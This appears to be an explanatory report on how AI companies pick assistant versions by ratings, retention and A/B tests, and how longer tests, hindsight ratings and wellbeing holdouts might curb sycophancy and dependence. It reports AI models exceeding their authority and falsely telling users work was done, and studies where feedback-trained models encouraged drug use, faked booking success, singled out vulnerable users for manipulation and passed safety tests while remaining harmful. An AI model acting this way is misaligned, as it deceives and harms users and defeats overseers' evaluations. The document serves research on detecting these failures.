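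Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said a new model had improved on "laziness" but "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authority and reporting its work to the user (Milwaukee Sun, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*). Beaumont (2026) likewise reports in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that OpenAI had to balance the model's greater persistence against unauthorised behaviour.

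Users might well have liked this model. A more persistent assistant finishes more of what people ask for, and someone who reads that a job is done may give a thumbs-up before discovering that it isn't. People could eventually return less often as they noticed the false reports, but probably not within a one-week test. Alignment tests can find the problem sooner by comparing the model's report with a record of what it did.

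The decision fits OpenAI's May 2025 commitment, which named deception as a reason to block a launch. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI would now hold back a flattering model that people loved. The published accounts cite internal alignment tests but no A/B results, so OpenAI may have had no favourable results to override. Unauthorised actions by an assistant can also cause damage that outsiders see at once, whereas flattery causes harm gradually and mostly in private.

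OpenAI was also under unusual scrutiny. The cancellation followed a summer of reports about AI systems misbehaving and came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump. Concern about its reputation would have pushed the company toward the same decision as its policy.

OpenAI has also moved some of its checks earlier. GPT-6 Astra, the model before the cancelled one, had to pass an alignment evaluation before OpenAI's staff could use it, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, sets out separate safeguards for research, internal use and public release. A model that fails before internal use never reaches an A/B test, so nobody has to weigh its safety against its popularity. Attachment that develops over several weeks is much harder to check for at that stage.

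### How other developers decide

Slingshot AI has published an unusually complete rule for deciding which version of its mental health chatbot to launch. It checked versions for safety and sycophancy before comparing retention, so higher retention could not make up for greater flattery. It then chose among the versions that passed by retention alone.

In October 2025, Character.AI, which lets people chat with invented characters, announced that it would stop minors from having open-ended conversations on its platform. The decision almost certainly reduced usage, and no ordinary comparison of engagement would have supported it. The company was facing heavy criticism over harm to young users, so it's hard to tell how much of the decision came from its own judgement.

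Developers can also disagree about when a safety concern should stop work. In August 2026 OpenAI paused some work on its models after finding that Astra posed potentially critical cybersecurity risks. A few days earlier Anthropic had insisted that its own safety measures were good enough that it didn't need to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The two companies may have had different evidence about different models. But each was evaluating its own safeguards, and a rival's release schedule gave it a reason to judge them sufficient.

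### Investigations, lawsuits and laws

By November 2025 the New York Times had counted almost 50 people who went through a mental health crisis while talking with ChatGPT. Three of them died, and nine went into hospital. A support group told the Wall Street Journal that it had collected 250 cases, the vast majority involving ChatGPT. These reports don't establish how often the chatbot caused a crisis. OpenAI says it is still unclear how large a role AI plays and whether the people affected would have become ill anyway.

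In June 2026, a group of states sent OpenAI a subpoena asking about sycophancy and how it keeps users engaged. The company said it would respond "constructively" and pointed to its protections for children and people in difficulty (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm*). A subpoena is a demand for information and doesn't mean investigators have found wrongdoing.

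Florida had sued earlier that month, and eight more states followed in October. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that ChatGPT's memory feature, which was on by default, drew users "further and further into engagement", and that minors became addicted. It also alleges that Altman personally chose which features to release, and asks the court to hold him liable. If the state proved that Altman made those choices, OpenAI's launch process would in practice include a final decision by one person, whatever its written policies require.

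Kentucky sued Character.AI's developer over a design that allegedly encourages emotional attachment. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) calls it the first state action against an AI chatbot. In December 2025, 42 attorneys general had already written to the company and other AI developers to demand safeguards against "sycophantic and delusional outputs". The article predicts that more states will bring similar suits under their existing consumer protection laws.

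A California law on companion chatbots requires providers to warn users that the chatbot is artificial and to have safety protocols that reduce mental health and suicide risks. A company that meets both requirements can still choose the version that brings the most people back. Lawsuits might have more effect on that choice, because a company that expects to hand over its test results has to consider how a judge would read them.

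## Whether longer tests would solve the problem

When OpenAI withdrew the flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025, it promised to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction" in its use of feedback. Joe Edelman, a co-founder of the Meaning Alignment Institute, which studies how AI could serve what people value, replied that long-term satisfaction would also correlate with addiction. Someone addicted to an assistant may well say they are satisfied with it and will probably keep using it.

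OpenAI returned to the subject in August 2025 but did not explain how it would tell a well-served user from a dependent one. A correlation with addiction doesn't make long-term satisfaction a worthless measure, since it presumably correlates with usefulness too. Whether longer tests would help depends on which behaviours they would stop rewarding and which they would start rewarding.

### Quick and slow effects

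An assistant's behaviour can help or harm people, quickly or slowly. The examples below assume that the company picks versions by ratings or return visits.

| | Good for the user | Bad for the user |
|---|---|---|
| Quick to act | The assistant explains a tax rule clearly. Short and long tests both favour this. | The assistant praises a weak business plan. Short tests favour this. Long tests favour it less, if users tire of the praise or lose money. |
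| Slow to act | The assistant gets a student to practise until their essays improve. Short tests mostly miss this and long tests favour it. | The assistant becomes someone's first resort, and they gradually stop taking problems to friends. Short tests mostly miss this and long tests favour it. |

A longer test rewards empty praise less and the student's progress more. It also rewards the other person's withdrawal from friends more, because that person, like the student, opens the assistant more often.

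Suppose both slow habits have a correlation of 0.05 with first-week return and 0.3 with return after six months. By the selection formula, a company that picks the best of five versions on first-week return would shift each habit by about 0.06 standard deviations. If it picked on six-month return, it would shift each by 0.35. The longer test makes selection about six times as strong for both the good habit and the bad one.

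### Why a longer test might help

Some behaviour that pleases people at first loses its appeal, as chatbots' warmth did in the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues. They conclude that short-term preferences, like those companies typically use in training, systematically overestimate how much people will approve of such behaviour later. Facebook, YouTube and Bing have all run tests in which a change that looked good or bad at first looked different months later.

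*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* explains this with a mathematical example about clickbait. Each misleading headline gets a click but also lowers the reader's trust in later recommendations. A system that considers only the next click always shows clickbait, while one that plans further ahead avoids it because it accounts for the lost trust. YouTube experimented with longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

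A company that looks far enough ahead may want people to use its product less today. *Learning to Suggest Breaks* (2022) models people who come back more often when what they get is valuable enough, but who lose interest with heavy use. In that model, a system can increase long-term engagement by sometimes suggesting a break. A company that counted only this week's messages would have no reason to suggest one.

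Longer tests also give people time to leave an assistant that serves them badly. How much protection this gives depends on how bad the service has to get before they leave.

### How bad it gets before people leave

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models a person as two decision-makers: an impulsive system 1, which reacts to whatever is in front of it, and a reflective system 2, which decides whether to open the product and thinks about how the session will go. The paper treats system 2's preferences as what the person really wants. It is about feeds of posts and videos, but the model can also describe a chat if each reply counts as an item.

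After each item, system 1 carries on automatically with probability p, which they call the content's moreishness. Otherwise system 2 decides. The person wants 1/(1 − q) items on average, where q is the chance after each item that they still want more. Each of those items is worth v, and each takes time that would have been worth W elsewhere. Once the person has had enough, impulse keeps them there for another p/(1 − p) items on average, which bring no benefit and still cost W each. This gives

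session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W × p/(1 − p)

The table uses invented values, with q = 0.8, v = 2 and W = 1 for the average user. In the last column, W varies evenly between 0.5 and 1.5 because some users have better alternative uses of their time than others.

| Moreishness p | Session length | Net benefit to the average user | Share of users who still visit |
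|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 | 100% |
| 0.75 | 8 | 2 | 75% |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 | 61% |
| 0.83 | 10 | 0 | 50% |

A company that selected for session length would keep moving down the table. Just past the last row, the average user's net benefit becomes negative and the user quits, which Kleinberg and colleagues compare to going "cold turkey". They prove that when only moreishness changes, the version with the most engagement leaves the user with no net benefit.

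They suggest that platforms also look at how many people choose to visit, because system 2 makes that choice. This measure would steer the company away from the lower rows of the table. But when p rises from 0 to 0.5, sessions get 20% longer and nobody leaves, although the average user loses a fifth of the benefit. The change would pass a test of any length that used session length and return visits. People's freedom to leave protects them from the worst versions but does little to prevent moderate harm.

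The company in this model wants to make users happy, but goes wrong because it assumes that people's behavior reflects what they want. Sessions can also be longer because the content takes longer to give people what they came for. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough. An assistant that spreads one answer over five messages would have the same effect.

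Kleinberg and colleagues say their model leaves out habit formation. This omission probably makes the model too optimistic about assistants people use every day, because someone with a strong habit may keep using one after it stops helping them.

A later paper, *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025), examines what users can do for themselves, using the example of a therapy chatbot with several modes. The person decides whether to start a session, impulse largely determines how long it lasts, and the algorithm chooses the default mode. Suppose one mode holds the person for 40 minutes and a more helpful one for 20. An algorithm that maximises time will keep offering the first until the person turns it down more than half the time. Even that wouldn't be enough with an A/B test, because the company chooses a default from the average of thousands of users, and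 one person's refusals hardly affect that average.

### When the assistant changes what people want

The paper that uses the clickbait example also explains why a longer horizon can make the problem worse. In its model, a person's state of mind (their preferences, beliefs and emotions) determines how they score the AI's actions. Those actions can change the person's state of mind, and therefore the scores.

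In one example, Alice asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. Its developers trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, and during training it learned that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than encouraging good habits does. Alice goes back to eating badly and is truly satisfied. A company that ran a year-long test and asked Alice at the end whether she was satisfied would record a success.

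A longer horizon can strengthen the incentive to change people, because it gives slow kinds of influence time to work and gives later gains time to outweigh any initial loss. For example, Bob dislikes conspiracy theories, so the first one he sees scores −100, but it also turns him into a believer, who scores each later one at +100. Showing Bob conspiracy theories therefore scores −100 in total over one step, 0 over two, +100 over three and +800 over ten.

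The paper proves a more general result for cases where the AI can permanently change a person once. If the change raises the average score per step by any fixed amount, then a long enough horizon makes it worthwhile, however much it lowers the score at first. The same effect can appear in a hypothetical A/B test of a new version that encourages users to share personal worries. Some find this intrusive, and daily active users fall by 1% for four weeks. After that, enough people rely on the assistant that daily active users are 0.25% above the control group's. If the company averages the effect over the whole test, the new version will look worse than the control in any test shorter than 20 weeks and better in any longer one.

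The AI in the paper plans ahead, while a company running A/B tests only chooses among finished versions. The incentive still matters because selection can favour a version that changes people, even if nobody intended it to.

The trial by Kirk and colleagues offers some evidence that reliance can grow while people find a chatbot less useful. People who discussed their emotional lives rated their chats 4.3 points out of 100 less helpful, on average, than people who debated policy. But they relied on the chatbot more, for example by acting on its advice or wanting to discuss problems with it between sessions. The gap in reliance grew from 7.2 points in the first week to 10.1 in the fourth. Part of this gap must come from the topics, since a debate about policy gives people little advice to act on. A company that measured reliance or return over a month might count the growth as a success.

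### Whose judgement counts

If an assistant can change people's preferences, a company that measures long-term satisfaction has to choose when to ask users about it. The paper compares eight possible objectives, four of which correspond to questions a company could ask them.

| Whose judgement counts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The user at each moment | An early dislike stops mattering once the assistant has changed the user |
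| The user at the end | The assistant can gain by changing the user, and early objections count for nothing |
| The user at the start | The assistant holds people to old preferences, including unhealthy ones |
| Every state of mind the user could reach, compared with having no assistant | The only acceptable behaviour may be to do nothing |

All eight either risk unwanted influence or are too cautious to be practical. The paper concludes that no change to the time horizon is guaranteed to remove the incentive to influence people. Its evidence consists of proofs and small invented examples, which show what can go wrong but give little indication of how often. The paper does not present the problem as hopeless, since people manage to help one another in acceptable ways without a theory of whose preferences count.

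A survey at the end of a long test reaches users after the assistant has had the most time to change them. A company could also ask people when they sign up what they want from the assistant, then ask months later whether they got it. If the two answers conflicted, the company would at least know it had to choose between them.

### Manipulation within two messages

Edelman's objection might be a reason for companies to stick to immediate feedback. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested the effects of optimizing LLMs for immediate feedback in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*.

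The researchers started with Llama 3, a small model from Meta that already had safety training. Other language models played users who chatted with it and gave its replies a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers trained the model on these ratings, collected new conversations and repeated the process. Each conversation lasted only one or two turns.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. When users wanted support for something dangerous, such as drug use, the model learned to encourage them. On political questions, it learned to agree with extreme views. When a booking tool failed and users disliked hearing about the error, the model learned to claim that the booking had gone through. Larger models from Google's Gemma family also became more harmful, which suggests that the result doesn't depend on one small model.

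Only some real people would reward such replies, so the researchers then made just 2% of the simulated users in the therapy-like chats do so. The model learned to recognise those users from descriptions of their character and behaved well with everyone else.

An A/B test would probably miss this. Suppose harmful replies lowered retention among the vulnerable 2% of users by 10 percentage points. Overall retention would fall by 0.2 points. By the rule of thumb for sample size, a company would need about 960,000 people in each group to detect that drop if baseline retention were 40%. If the replies made vulnerable people more dependent instead, retention would rise.

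A longer test would help with some of these behaviours, since someone with a false booking will eventually discover it at the airport. But when Williams and colleagues used another model to filter out harmful conversations before training, the assistant largely stopped lying and learned to talk people out of booking at all. A longer test would not expose this behaviour in the same way, because people who decide against a trip have no missing booking to discover.

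The experiments don't show whether longer horizons make manipulation worse. The researchers tried conversations of up to ten steps, but training became unstable and harm didn't increase much. They expect manipulation to become more effective as training methods for long conversations improve. The simulated users are also a serious limitation, because the researchers wrote their weaknesses into them.

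Since then, two companies have reported what happened when they trained models on real users' reactions. OpenAI said that its April 2025 update went beyond flattery and sometimes fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Meta reported much milder side effects in a chatbot trained on users' heart reactions. Training on immediate approval therefore doesn't always produce behaviour as extreme as in the simulations, though neither account shows whether a small minority of users received worse treatment.

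### Asking people once they know the outcome

A company could get more informative feedback by waiting until people know whether the assistant's advice worked. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained models this way in *RLHS*, using simulated outcomes.

Liang and colleagues' main example is a shopping chatbot. A simulated customer asks about products and decides whether to buy one. In ordinary training, the customer rates the chat right after deciding. In their new method, hindsight simulation, a language model first predicts what would happen next, for example that the new television doesn't have the resolution the customer needed. The customer rates the chat after seeing this outcome.

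Models that Liang and colleagues trained on immediate ratings became more popular with the simulated customers but less useful to them. The models learned to claim that products had features they lacked. Liang and colleagues also randomly assigned 200 people to a chatbot trained in one of the two ways. Participants rated it right after deciding whether to buy, and again after buyers learned whether their purchase met the requirement.

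| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating right after the chat (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Purchases regretted | 64% | 23% |

An A/B test using immediate ratings would have found almost no difference between the two chatbots. A company would need about 6,400 people in each group to detect the 0.05-point gap, and it would then pick the misleading chatbot. With ratings given after the outcome, about 26 people per group would be enough to show that the other chatbot was better. So asking for ratings later can help more than greatly increasing the sample size.

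The simulated outcome is hard for a chatbot to distort, because the language model that predicts it isn't given what the chatbot said. Overselling a television can persuade the customer to buy it, but doesn't make the television perform better in the simulation. If the simulation consistently overrates some kind of product, though, the method can still reward a chatbot for recommending it.

The simplest longer test for an AI company would be to ask people a week later whether the assistant's advice had worked. That would expose false claims and overconfident advice, but an assistant could still do well by giving advice too vague to fail or by discouraging people from acting. In Liang and colleagues' experiment, people who bought nothing learned nothing new before their second rating. Their method is also a poor fit for dependence, because there is no single moment when its outcome becomes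 clear. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that outcomes with many stages over a long period need more elaborate simulation.

### Holdouts that measure wellbeing

A company could use a holdout to compare people's wellbeing as well as how much they use the assistant. That would detect the case in the table of the person who has stopped taking problems to friends, but only if the change left them lonelier. Kirk and colleagues' trial is a model for such a study because it measured appeal, attachment and emotional health separately.

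A company with hundreds of millions of users could feasibly run a test large enough to detect small differences in wellbeing. By the rule of thumb for sample size, each group needs about 16/δ² completed surveys, where δ is the difference to be detected, measured in standard deviations. Detecting a difference of 0.05 standard deviations takes 6,400 surveys per group, and detecting 0.02 takes 40,000. If 2% of users answer, the second study needs two million people in each group.

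Harm to a few people is much harder to detect. If a version lowers the wellbeing of 2% of users by half a standard deviation, the average falls by only 0.01 standard deviations, and a company would need 160,000 surveys per group to detect the change. It would do better to choose in advance which users to examine. In its 2025 research with MIT, OpenAI found that people with a stronger tendency towards attachment, and those who saw the AI as a friend, were more likely to experience negative effects. These findings are correlations, but they are a reasonable basis for choosing which users to examine first.

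Wellbeing surveys are easy to distort. Unhappy users may leave before the survey arrives, so a version that drove them away would look better for wellbeing than it was. A survey sent right after a cheerful conversation would favour warm chatbots, though the improvement in mood may not last. Questions about sleep or time spent with friends would be harder to influence than questions about mood, especially if someone other than the company sent them.

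The results of longer tests also have to reach the people who decide on launches. In May 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that its ongoing research on emotional reliance was not yet part of its release process.

### Asking people who have stopped

A company could also ask former users whether they want to come back. In Kleinberg and colleagues' terms, someone who has been away for weeks is more likely to answer with system 2, the deliberate part of the mind, because they don't have a reply from the assistant in front of them.

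People who leave by choice are probably less happy with the assistant than those who stay, so to compare versions fairly, a company would need to pay a random sample of each version's users to stop for a while. By Allcott, Gentzkow and Song's estimates for phone apps, only about 9% of a habit would remain after a six-week break. If people who had used an assistant daily didn't want to return after such a break, much of their use was probably habit.

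This method would be less useful for detecting attachment. Someone who misses an assistant like a friend, as some people missed GPT-4o, would say in a survey that they wanted to return. The company would also have to ask why, and some people wouldn't know.

A company could easily improve its score by asking the question after two days, when people miss the assistant most, or by sending reminders during the break. People may also return to an assistant because it holds years of their conversations, even if they would prefer a rival. Offering to transfer that history to a competitor before asking would remove much of this effect.

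### Testing whether an assistant tries to keep people

Companies can test some behaviour before any user sees a new version. Some writers on AI safety propose evaluations that check whether an assistant tries to retain people by means other than helping them. Such a test could count unnecessary follow-up questions, or check whether the assistant recommends a free rival when its own product charges for the same feature. The audit of companion apps that recorded how they replied to a goodbye shows that such tests are practical.

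Standard test prompts could miss the worst behaviour. Williams and colleagues' manipulative models often scored about the same as the original model on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity. If 2% of 1,000 test users are vulnerable and the model manipulates half of them, only ten replies will be harmful. The researchers used a more revealing comparison, giving the model conversations that differed only in whether the user seemed gullible or independent. If its advice changed with the user's character, the company would have a clear warning.

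Companies can also train a model to pass such tests without fixing the problem. When Williams and colleagues added safety examples to the training, the models did better on the public tests but remained almost as harmful in the therapy-like chats. A company would therefore need to keep some tests out of training and examine real conversations. Even then, graders will sometimes disagree about whether a follow-up question is helpful or simply prolongs the chat.

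A live test can help with those cases. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest interrupting people's sessions with a break reminder to see whether they leave. Those who still want something will carry on, but those there on impulse may leave. If many more people left at the reminder under a new version, that would suggest the version was keeping them longer than they wanted.

ChatGPT already shows such reminders, so OpenAI could make this comparison in its A/B tests. In the example the company published, the two buttons read "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful". Neither button fits a user who wants to stop because the conversation was a waste of time.
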